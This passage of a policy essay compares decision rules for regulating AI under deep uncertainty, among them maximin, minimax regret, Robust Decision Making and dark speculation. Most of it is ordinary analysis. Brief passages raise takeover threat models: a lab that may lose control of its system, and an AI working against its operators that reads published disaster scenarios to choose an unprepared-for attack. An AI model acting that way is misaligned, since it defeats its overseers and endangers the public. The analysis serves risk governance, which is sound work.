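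Waiting has the highest expected value, by one point. If the probability of the harmful state stays at 9%, testing becomes better than waiting once the probability of the catastrophic state reaches about 1.2%, and the moratorium becomes better than testing only at about 55%. Given these payoffs, an official who can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20% should therefore choose testing.

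Under the principle of insufficient reason, people who know nothing about the probabilities treat all states as equally likely. Sunstein calls this essentially arbitrary, since not knowing the probabilities is no reason to think them equal. The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the states. Suppose officials split the catastrophic state into a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control over AI, all with the same payoffs as before. Each of the five states now has a probability of one-fifth, so the chance of catastrophe rises from one-third to three-fifths. Although nobody has learned anything new about AI, the moratorium now has a higher average payoff (4) than testing (−6).

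### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a 1950 book, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. It resembles the precautionary principle in environmental politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an often-quoted example, the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version is mild, because "cost-effective" leaves room to weigh costs. Maximin is much stricter, because it compares options only by their worst results.

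The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances and gave three conditions that favour it. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on those conditions. He imagined a choice between option A, which leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either getting $50 or being slapped on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the odds and little need for the extra $50 would be foolhardy to pick A.

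Applied to the most capable AI models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to a catastrophe caused by AI.
2. People care little about what they could gain from unrestricted development beyond what restriction would secure for them.
3. Unrestricted development could lead to outcomes that people could hardly accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic, and not merely imaginable.
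5. When all this is true, a government should choose the option with the least bad worst case.
6. Restriction has the least bad worst case.
7. A government should therefore restrict the development of these models.

The first three premises are Rawls's conditions, and Gardiner added the requirement of realism. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) makes an explicit maximin case for regulating AI. Tokson is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of human extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. (The median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament said 3%.) He adds that forecasters can draw on real precedents, such as AI systems that have pursued the wrong goals and species that humans have driven extinct.

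This evidence supports the claim that the danger is realistic but is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody knows the probabilities. If governments can rely on a figure near 10%, expected value already justifies a good deal of regulation and they don't need maximin. If they can't, the survey shows only that experts are worried. Tokson could answer that an estimate too rough for a cost-benefit calculation can still show that a danger isn't fanciful. That is reasonable, but it makes the choice of policy depend heavily on the line between realistic and fanciful. The philosopher Hopster notes that several defenders of precaution require such a line, under different names. Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is making a judgement about its probability. Officials who disagree about where the line falls are therefore disagreeing about probabilities. In the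 table, that disagreement would affect the choice of policy, because an official who rules out the catastrophic state as unrealistic must switch from the moratorium to testing, whose worst result is then 60.

Sunstein's main objection is that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Gardiner argued that the cost of stabilising greenhouse gas emissions, though large, was manageable. A defender of the AI argument has to show that the losses from restricting AI would be similarly manageable. This is easier to show for a limit on a few of the most capable models than for a limit on AI in general, and for a short delay than for a permanent ban. If the lost gains were trivial, maximin would be right but uninteresting, since anyone would pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe.

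Precaution can also create dangers, so restriction may not have the least bad worst case. Suppose a moratorium in one country lets less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, so that its payoff in the catastrophic state is −600 instead of 0. Maximin then leads to testing. A society also can't apply maximin to every hazard at once. Sunstein imagines ten or more possible catastrophes of unknown probability alongside as many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. A society that spends everything on preventing even one of the catastrophes has nothing left for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

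Gardiner also rejects the common objection that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, because the objection presupposes probabilities that people in this position lack. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and choosing the safer option means giving up little. But where catastrophe is a real possibility, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he includes AI among his examples. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than any single principle.

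Maximin may also support stricter policies than its supporters want. Tokson compares regulation with waiting, and he praises SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Maximin ranks testing above waiting, but it ranks a moratorium above both. Someone who wants tests but no ban needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that a ban would forgo benefits, which maximin leaves out.

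### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage criticised Wald's rule as too pessimistic in a 1951 review of Wald's book, and suggested an alternative that became known as minimax regret. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best payoff is 100 in the benign state, 60 in the harmful state and 0 in the catastrophic state. In the benign state, for example, testing has a regret of 10 and the moratorium a regret of 90. Across all the states, the largest regret is 60 for testing, 90 for the moratorium and 500 for waiting, so the rule favours testing.

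*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, although the two agree only in special cases. The difference matters most when one state is terrible whatever the government does. Suppose other countries' AI models cause the catastrophe, and the payoffs in that state are −500 for waiting, −490 for testing and −489 for a moratorium. Maximin still selects the moratorium, because its payoff in that state is one point higher than testing's. Minimax regret selects testing, because its largest regret is now only 10.

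Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason why planners of energy systems and other infrastructure prefer minimax regret. They also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. Minimax regret had a modestly lower average cost than the worst-case rule (0.329 versus 0.343), though the setting was very simple.

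A defect of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice among the others. Suppose an official adds a fourth option to the table, the forced dismantling of existing AI data centres, with payoffs of −200, −200 and 40. Its largest regret is 300, so minimax regret rejects it. But it raises the best payoff in the catastrophic state from 0 to 40, which adds 40 to every other option's regret in that state. The largest regret of testing rises from 60 to 100, while that of the moratorium stays at 90, so the government switches from testing to the moratorium. Neither maximin nor expected value has this problem.

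The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954, and Anderson and Zachary show that it has practical consequences. When a planner chooses between projects that companies propose, a company could exploit the rule through its choice of proposals. A campaigner for a moratorium could likewise ask officials to assess an extreme option that has no hope of adoption. Such tactics have a limit, because adding an option that is never strictly best does not change how minimax regret ranks the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this weaker condition. The dismantling option matters because it is the best in one state. With a payoff of −10 there, it would have changed nothing. A government could reduce the problem by fixing and publishing its list of serious options before anyone calculates regrets.

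The list of states can be manipulated in the same way, under both maximin and minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Robust satisficing partly addresses this problem by testing options against far more scenarios and looking for options that do acceptably across many of them.

### Manski's defence of minimax regret

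Charles Manski, the rule's best-known advocate among economists, argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) that an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best available whichever state turns out to be real. Testing fits this description in the table because it is never more than 60 points from the best choice, whereas waiting may be 500 points away. An expected-value calculation does not guarantee this closeness, and it needs a probability distribution that nobody can credibly supply in many policy problems.

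Manski answers the objection about added options by arguing that consistency is the wrong test. In *Discourse on Social Planning under Uncertainty*, he separates theories that judge a rule by its results from theories that judge it by axioms such as Savage's. He writes that support for an axiom rests on introspection, so nobody should expect agreement on it, and that he cares whether governments make good decisions in the particular cases they face. This defends the rule well for a planner working alone with an honest list of options, but it is less persuasive in politics, where interested parties help to write the list.

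Manski also shows that minimax regret can justify using two policies at once. Imagine a state that has to choose between two methods of auditing hiring software, where A may be up to 30 points better than B or up to 10 points worse. If M(A) is the most by which A could be better and M(B) the most by which B could be, the share of companies that should get method B is

M(B) ÷ [M(A) + M(B)]

This is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The largest regret is then 7.5 points whichever method is better, compared with 10 if every company uses A and 30 if every company uses B. Assigning the methods at random also creates an experiment, so the state can revise the shares as results arrive. Some people object that similar companies should be treated similarly. Manski replies that they all have the same chance of each method beforehand, though he concedes they end up with different ones.

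The formula assumes that total benefit is the sum of what happens at each company. That is plausible for hiring software but not for catastrophic risk, because a single untested model could cause a disaster. Testing models from half of all developers may therefore remove much less than half of the danger.

### Caution from expected value

A government can also reach cautious conclusions without giving up probabilities. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A planner who maximises expected output minus damages, with no special dislike of risk, should let a sector adopt the new technology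 once

αN − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N ÷ (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from adopting now, where N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from getting stuck, which equals the old technology's output for all later years, plus the new technology's damages, δN, minus the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are g_O and g_N.

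As years pass without a disaster, the planner grows more confident that none is coming, so adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, damages are one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

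A better technology should spread more slowly only when its damages are large, because damages grow along with the technology's abilities, while a delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The size of the effect in the example also depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. The formula divides net damages by the discount rate minus the growth rate (ρ − g_N), which multiplies them by about 71 when growth is 2.6% and by 500 when it is 3.8%.

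In the model, companies bear only part of the damages, so they adopt too early. A separate tax for each sector would correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the damages. A single tax on all sectors delays adoption without changing which sectors adopt first, which is a problem if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. The alternative is to let low-damage sectors adopt freely and keep high-damage ones out until the technology has a safer record. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as support for the EU's practice of regulating AI by how risky its use is.

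All of this relies on probabilities that maximin and minimax regret avoid. The planner knows the initial chance of disaster and how quickly a disaster would reveal itself, and learns at the same speed however few sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values in their model are hugely uncertain, and that early adoption might in reality raise the risk or teach people to use the technology safely. The arrival rate alone makes a large difference. They assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. With growth of 2.6%, their formula allows about 3% of sectors to have adopted after 20 years without a disaster. If the average is 100 years instead, it allows about 31%.

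## Testing a policy against many possible futures

A table with three states of the world leaves out most of what could happen to a rule about AI. Robust Decision Making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, replaces those three states with hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Because the method is designed for deep uncertainty, analysts start with a proposed policy rather than a forecast, and look for the futures in which the policy fails.

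### How the method works

1. Officials, analysts and affected groups list four things: the uncertainties they can't control, the policy levers they can, the causal relationships that connect both to results, and the measures of success.
2. Analysts write the relationships into a computer model and simulate each policy in many futures. A future is one combination of values for the uncertainties.
3. They search the results, usually with an algorithm, for a short description of the futures in which a policy misses its target.
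4. The group compares how the policies perform under those conditions and what each would cost.
5. The group revises the policy, and the analysts simulate it again, often adding futures that might break the new version.

The invented testing rule, which costs $200 million a year and aims to prevent a $50 billion accident, illustrates these steps on a small scale. Suppose we are uncertain about the yearly probability of the accident and the share of that risk that testing removes, which is low if developers train their models to pass the test. Four values of each make sixteen futures. The table gives the rule's net benefit in each, in millions of dollars a year.

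| Yearly probability of the accident | Testing removes 15% of the risk | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −163 | −125 | −50 | 25 |
| 1% | −125 | −50 | 100 | 250 |
| 2% | −50 | 100 | 400 | 700 |
| 4% | 100 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

The rule pays for itself in ten futures and loses money in six, where the accident is unlikely, the test is weak, or both. Officials can't change how dangerous AI is, but they can improve the test. Suppose unannounced tests with secret questions cost another $20 million a year and ensure that testing removes at least half of the risk. The revised rule then pays for itself in 13 futures, and the three remaining failures are all in the top row. Officials now know to monitor the level of danger, because good evidence that it is as low as 0.5% a year would be a reason to drop the rule. They also know that the next round should challenge the assumption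 that secret questions stay secret.

### Exploratory and predictive models

The model behind this table is exploratory, meaning that it computes what would follow from assumptions that may be wrong. A predictive model instead combines what scientists know into a substitute for the real world, which they check against observations.

The distinction grew out of an argument at RAND. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the builders of RAND's combat simulations to predict the coming war. The builders declined, saying their models were meant to give insight. The sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions. Steven Bankes answered in 1993 that a model that can't predict may still help if analysts run it under many different assumptions and study the pattern of results.

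A climate study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert, published in 2000, shows why analysts might want to test a policy against many possible futures. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two in 1,611 futures. Their model reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years in every one, yet the projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten, so fitting the past was not enough to single out one forecast. Robalino and Lempert could still identify when the combination might beat the tax alone. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), this can happen if energy users differ in their preferences and either clean technology gains greatly from wider use or users learn about it by adopting it.

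### Lima's water plan

*Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to Lima, a desert city of almost ten million people. SEDAPAL, the city's water utility, planned to build twelve projects by 2040 at a cost of $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for $400 million. It had based the plan on recent population trends and the historical climate, both of which could change.

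| Element | In the Lima study |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Yearly demand in 2040, from 730 million to 1,790 million cubic metres (it was 855 million at the time); river flows, scaled to rainfall projections that ran from 60% less to 90% more; whether three contested projects could go ahead |
| Policy levers | The 14 reservoirs, tunnels, treatment plants and other projects, in any combination |
| Relationships | A simulation of the city's rivers, reservoirs, canals and treatment plants |
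| Measures of success | Meeting at least 90% of demand 90% of the time; cost |

The team drew 300 combinations of demand and river flow, and considered each with and without the three contested projects. It tested the existing system first, then the full plan, then smaller sets of projects. It found that SEDAPAL did not need every project and could save 25% of the investment, or more than $600 million. The team sorted the projects into those worth building whatever happens and those that could wait, and named the changes in demand, river flow or feasibility that should trigger the later ones. Even the full plan could not supply enough water in every future, so the utility turned its attention to water pricing and ways to reduce demand.

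The saving is a simulated result, and no one will know for decades whether Lima has enough water. But the study changed a real investment plan without anyone having to agree on a forecast of Peru's climate. Kalra and colleagues also credit it with helping the utility win support from the regulators and budget agencies that had to approve the spending.

### Robust satisficing and the problem of counting

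People who use the method usually judge policies by robust satisficing, which means they prefer the policy that does well enough across the widest range of futures. "Well enough" can mean meeting a fixed standard, as in Lima, or having small regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in that future. RAND's researchers have mostly used regret.

The share of futures in which a policy succeeds depends on which futures are included. The revised testing rule pays for itself in 13 of 16 futures, or 81%. Suppose a second team thinks that accidents may be much rarer, and adds rows for yearly probabilities of 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The rule loses money in all twelve new futures, so its score falls to 13 out of 28, or 46%, and doing nothing is now better in most futures. Both teams counted every future once, which has the same effect as giving all futures equal probabilities. The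 principle of insufficient reason has the same defect. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the operations researchers who introduced robustness as a criterion in 1972 acknowledged that their measure matched this principle exactly if every acceptable outcome had a value of 1 and every other outcome a value of 0.

This is awkward for a method whose supporters reject made-up probabilities. One reply is to count probability estimates instead of futures, and to prefer the policy whose expected result is acceptable under most of the estimates that the evidence allows. Leonard Savage objected to this kind of move because someone who gives equal weight to estimates of 1% and 9% in effect believes 5%, and so has a single probability after all. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection can perhaps be answered, because it assumes that one of the estimates is correct and that nobody knows which. If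 the evidence is too thin for any single number to be correct, then the share of estimates that favour a policy isn't a probability of anything. They add that people in the field often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. This answer also doesn't help most studies, which count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

A better defence is that the main product is the set of conditions under which a policy fails, rather than the count. Kalra and colleagues say that 300 futures was an arbitrary number and that 250 or 500 might have worked as well, but 300 was enough to show when each set of projects fails. Those conditions don't depend on how many futures the analysts include. Both teams in the testing example would find that the revised rule loses money whenever it cuts the yearly risk by less than 0.44 percentage points. Helgeson (2018) similarly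 argues in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that these methods mainly help people to structure a decision before they make it. In one of his examples, engineers want Boston to have enough water in 95% of years. They first work out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the existing reservoirs fall short. Climate scientists then have to judge only how likely those combinations are, which is much easier than forecasting the climate in detail.

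This defence is convincing but incomplete, because officials still have to choose, and to do so they must again rely on either probabilities or counting. Robalino and Lempert handled this by showing which climate policy is better for each pair of probabilities a reader might assign to severe climate damage and to an economy that departs from the textbook model. Readers could then see what they would have to believe to prefer the tax alone.

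Sorting results into successes and failures also discards information about how bad the failures are. Helgeson acknowledges this limitation in the Boston case, where "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortage to a severe one. This limitation matters more for AI. Suppose policy A narrowly misses its target in 20 futures out of 100, while policy B meets it in 95 and leads to a collapse of government in the other 5. B succeeds in more futures, 95 to 80, so robust satisficing favours it. If success means only avoiding a collapse, A succeeds in more, 100 to 95, so whoever sets the standard may decide which policy is favoured.

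Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why analysts should look for a policy that is good enough in most cases, instead of one that is best in most cases. They answer by treating each probability estimate as a voter. Suppose 60% of the estimates favour combining a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% favour the tax alone. If each estimate votes for its favourite, the combination wins. But if officials draft two versions of the combination, one with a larger subsidy, each version may get 30% of the vote, and the tax alone wins with 40%. Similarly, a moratorium on AI could beat mandatory testing simply because officials had drafted two testing rules. Robust satisficing avoids this problem because it works like approval voting, in which each voter supports every option it finds acceptable.

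The argument holds only if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed standard. If it means having small regret, adding an option can change which of the others count as acceptable, as happens with minimax regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, which departs from RAND's usual practice. They add that a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and other voting systems that need no standard of acceptability might do better than approval voting. There is also little evidence that robust satisficing leads to better long-term outcomes, because those outcomes aren't known yet. Existing studies test how decision-makers use these tools and what they think of them.

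### What has been tried for AI

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of an AI rule. Lempert (2025) makes the general case for such work in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, arguing that relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to poor decisions when experts and officials are sure to be surprised. Lempert recommends using several models side by side and developing policies with the people they affect.

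The main obstacle is probably the causal relationships, the third item on the method's opening list. Lima's engineers had a standard simulator for rivers and reservoirs, and the uncertain quantities were inputs to equations they trusted. Nobody has an equivalent for the AI industry. A serious version of the testing example would need to model how developers respond to a test, how fast new abilities spread to other countries, and how governments react to a first accident. Analysts could run several rival models, but if every model left out the same response, running them more times would not reveal it.

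Narrower rules would be easier to study. For California's automated-decision rules, the state's economists averaged the costs at three possible levels of coverage. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would have kept the three cases separate and looked for the level of coverage at which the rules stop being worth their cost.

Researchers have mostly used exercises with people instead of large simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. Participants had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI, while governments and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. Their recommendations depended on their answers to a few underlying questions, such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them,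 and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better biological surveillance and early warning.

The Lima study by Kalra's team tested a set of policies in hundreds of futures, whereas these RAND exercises put ten groups of people through one scenario. The results are good evidence about where informed people disagree, and a later simulation could use those disagreements as its list of uncertainties. The results are much weaker evidence about which policy is robust. People who have just spent a session fighting an imaginary pandemic will naturally want more disease surveillance, but they might have set other priorities after an imaginary attack on the power grid. Surveillance may still be a robust choice, since it would also help against natural outbreaks, but the exercises don't show this.

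The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes a test that needs only a writer. The group, known for its detailed forecast *AI 2027*, asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and check whether every company and government is still acting in its own interest. The writer may find, for example, that an international agreement on AI safety depends on countries not looking for ways to break it.

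One of the group's examples tests a policy of making AI developers legally liable for harm. In the story, an American company is using a powerful AI system to speed up its own research fifty-fold and can't tell whether the system is safe. A Chinese rival is two months behind, so the company must either continue and accept that it may lose control of the system, or stop and give up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit has little influence on that choice. The group concedes that liability might matter a great deal in a different story, such as one about criminals misusing AI. The group also changed one of its own plans after testing it this way. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realised that neither country could check the other's compliance, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop verification technology.

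A story can reveal a gap in a plan, but it can't show how often the gap would matter. The AI Futures Project admits that a detailed story can make its writers overconfident and tie them to one version of the future, and that a proposal that passes the test may still be bad. The test is most informative when a proposal's supporters can't write a believable story in which it works. The group's examples are deliberately simple, and it offers no evidence yet that using the test improves policies.

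Language models could make such exercises much cheaper. A model can play a regulator, a developer or a foreign government, so analysts could run the same scenario thousands of times with and without a rule. The results would still be exploratory, however many runs there were. Runs of the same model also aren't independent, because they share its biases. If the model tends to portray companies as more law-abiding than they are, almost any rule will look effective. Analysts could check for this by simulating a law whose effects are already known, although the test would be too easy for a model whose training data described those effects.

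### Dark speculation

All of these methods work only with futures that someone has thought of. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether to endorse the argument that a policy's success in every imagined future is reason to expect it to cope with unimagined ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to expand the set of imagined futures.

Carpenter and colleagues start from the fact that a probability can only be assigned to a defined event. A regulator assessing a new medicine may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what its consequences are. The vocabulary, tests and reporting systems used to count drug injuries took more than a century to build. Nothing comparable exists for the worst harms AI might cause. An analyst who relies on past events will leave out unprecedented disasters, and so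 will treat their probability as zero without ever having considered them. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

Under the proposed remedy, an agency writes a detailed account of one hypothetical catastrophe, including who does what and the points at which someone could have stopped it. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency adds their figures to the estimates for disasters that have actually happened, publishes the result and repeats the process with a new scenario.

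The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the time of day and the wind. No such attack has ever happened. The programme mainly asks about losses, which insurers can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. Dark speculation also needs the probability of the event, and underwriters have much less information for estimating that.

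Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model. The expected yearly loss from a type of disaster is λ × ξ, where λ is the average number of such disasters a year and ξ is the average loss from each. An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically notices the danger only with probability π, and therefore underestimates the expected loss, on average, by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose an unprecedented disaster would happen once in fifty years on average and cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If π is 25%, the analyst's estimate is too low by $1.5 billion a year on average. In the model, speculation helps most in the early rounds and when ordinary analysts are slow to notice new dangers. The agency should continue as long as the expected benefit of another round exceeds the cost of writing the story and having it priced.

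The formula measures the gap between the two analysts' estimates, and neither analyst knows the truth. The gap is an error by the ordinary analyst only if the underwriters are right on average, which the main model assumes. For an event that has never happened, there is no claims record to correct them. Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens if the assumption fails. If frightened underwriters exaggerate a danger, the process could lead a regulator to ban something harmless, and an analyst who had never heard the story would have done better. This is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate, because underwriters who did not help write a story can more easily call it far-fetched.

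Some problems would remain even with excellent underwriters. The agency will fail to imagine some harms however many rounds it completes, and the method does not estimate how large those harms are. Writers may keep returning to dangers that resemble familiar ones, and a long list of priced disasters could make officials wrongly confident that the list is complete. Publishing the stories could also give criminals ideas. An AI system working against its operators might read them too, and choose an attack that nobody had prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to correct and build on them.

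The model also leaves out the benefits of AI. A regulator could use it to estimate that a type of disaster has an expected cost of $2 billion a year and still not know how much of that cost a testing rule would prevent.

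## Cause and effect between technology, companies and governments

How much harm a testing rule prevents depends on what developers, their customers and other governments do once it is law. AI governance involves multi-level causation, meaning that technical systems, companies, markets and governments all affect one another. A law can change how engineers design a product, the design can change which companies win customers, and those companies may then press for a different law. Standard analysis usually treats cause and effect as running one way, from the rule to companies' conduct to the outcome.

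### Coleman's diagram

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the sociologist James Coleman breaks a claim about a whole society into three smaller claims. His example is Max Weber's thesis that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. Protestant doctrine gives believers certain values, people with those values approach work and money differently, and their behaviour helps bring about a capitalist economy. A diagram of the argument runs down from society to individuals, across, and up again, and sociologists call it Coleman's boat because of its shape.

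Coleman found that Weber said almost nothing about the last step. A capitalist economy needs workers and employers whose roles fit together, and having many diligent people doesn't automatically produce one. He made a similar complaint about theories that explain revolutions by frustration, since frustrated people still have to organise before they can overthrow a government.

Ylikoski (2021), in *Understanding the Coleman boat*, reads each arrow in the diagram as a claim about what would happen if someone changed its starting point. For example, when a parliament changes the law on parental leave, parents get new opportunities to look after small children, and this changes how many hours they work in a year. The actors in the lower half of the diagram can be companies as well as people.

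Coleman had a practical reason for looking below the level of the whole society: people lower down have to carry out a national government's policy changes, and what they do determines the result. He accepted that simpler methods sometimes predict better. A forecast based on recent weather nearby can beat a model of air masses, but its advantage disappears quickly for forecasts further ahead. A standard cost estimate for an AI rule may likewise work well for the first year and badly for the tenth.

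### California's rules, down to the software and back up

California's automated-decision rules apply only where software wholly or largely replaces human judgement, so an employer whose software rejects job applicants automatically can either pay to comply or put a person back into the decision. A software vendor that wants to keep such customers might replace the automatic rejection with a ranked list for recruiters. Applicants may benefit if recruiters read the applications. But if recruiters approve the list in a few seconds, the same people lose out as before, and the employer will claim that the rules no longer apply.

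The total harm from biased hiring software depends on whether employers use the same product, as well as on how biased each product is. Someone rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but if a hundred employers license the same product, that person may be rejected by all of them. A rule that drove small vendors out of business could therefore make the remaining products fairer and still leave some people rejected everywhere they apply. The rule could also affect hiring outside California, because a vendor may find it cheaper to sell the redesigned product everywhere than to maintain two versions.

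There is also some evidence that companies influence government. Business groups attacked the 2024 proposal, and the state's privacy agency narrowed the rules the following year. Lobbying may have led to the change, but the agency could also have had its own reasons. Either way, an analyst who treated the 2024 text as fixed was evaluating rules that never took effect.

### Niches, regimes and landscapes

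Coleman's diagram suits a single rule over a few years. Over decades, technologies, habits and laws change together. Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, describe such changes at three levels:

- A niche is a small network of people developing a new technology, which usually performs badly at first and needs protection from ordinary competition.
- A regime is the established way of doing things, including engineers' habits, past investments, regulations and users' routines.
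- The landscape is everything that people in the niche and the regime can't influence in the short run, from slow demographic change to wars and oil shocks.

A new technology breaks through when it has matured in its niche and outside pressure has weakened the regime. In hiring, the regime includes recruiters, CVs, job boards and discrimination law. A start-up's interviewing software would be a niche, and a pandemic that closed offices would be a landscape shock that might give it a chance to spread. If the shock came while the software was still poor, recruiters might improve their old methods, but if it came ten years later, they might replace them.

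Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI as a whole. Finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, infrastructure makes AI capabilities possible, and capabilities may raise productivity. Expectations of productivity then attract or deter further finance. On this account, a limit on data centres would affect investors as well as engineers. Herrera presents these links as concepts for others to test and does not estimate how strong they are.

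The boundaries of a regime are also unclear. Geels and Schot discuss critics who point out that a switch from coal to gas is a change of regime if the regime is the fuel, but a minor adjustment if the regime is the whole electricity system. In *The multi-level perspective on sustainability transitions*, Geels answers seven criticisms, including the charge that the landscape is a catch-all for whatever the other levels leave out. These weaknesses make the framework a poor forecasting tool, and it works better as a checklist of factors that a cost-benefit analysis has implicitly held constant.

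### Four feedbacks

Analysts can make at least four different mistakes when cause and effect run both ways.

| Feedback | What changes | The analyst's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas critique | How people behave, because they expect a rule | Forecasting from behaviour under the old rules |
| Goodhart's law | How well a metric tracks the goal | Reading a better score as a better outcome |
| Performative prediction | The outcome, because people act on a forecast | Judging the forecast as if it had no influence |
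| Regulated firms shaping later rules | The rule | Treating the rule as fixed |

**People adapting to a rule.** The American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the equations economists used to evaluate policies would not stay the same once the policies changed. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, sets out the argument with two equations:

Y(t+1) = F(Y(t), X(t), θ, u(t))

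X(t) = G(Y(t), λ, v(t))

Y is the state of the economy, X is the policy in force, and u and v are random shocks. The numbers in θ describe how the economy responds, and those in λ describe how the government sets policy. Economists had estimated θ from past data and treated it as fixed. Lucas objected that θ depends on λ, because people act on what they expect the government to do. A company will hurry to buy new machines if it expects a tax credit for them to end next year, but not if it expects the credit to last.

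The same problem could affect a forecast of how many firms California's rules will cover. Suppose a survey taken before the rules finds that 40% of firms let software make hiring decisions alone. That share may fall once keeping a human reviewer brings a legal advantage.

How much this matters varies from case to case. Rudebusch simulated an American economy in which people look ahead, and changed the central bank's interest-rate rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve's had changed. A simpler model that ignored expectations remained remarkably stable, although in theory it should have broken down. Such stability can arise when policy changes are small or when people respond to them weakly. This offers some reassurance to analysts evaluating a minor amendment to an AI law. But the first law for a whole industry is a much larger change, and analysts have no earlier law from which to estimate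 the response.

**Metrics can lose their meaning.** The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The catchier version, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997, cited in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*). Strathern's version is too sweeping. The newsletter essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which began modern inflation targeting.

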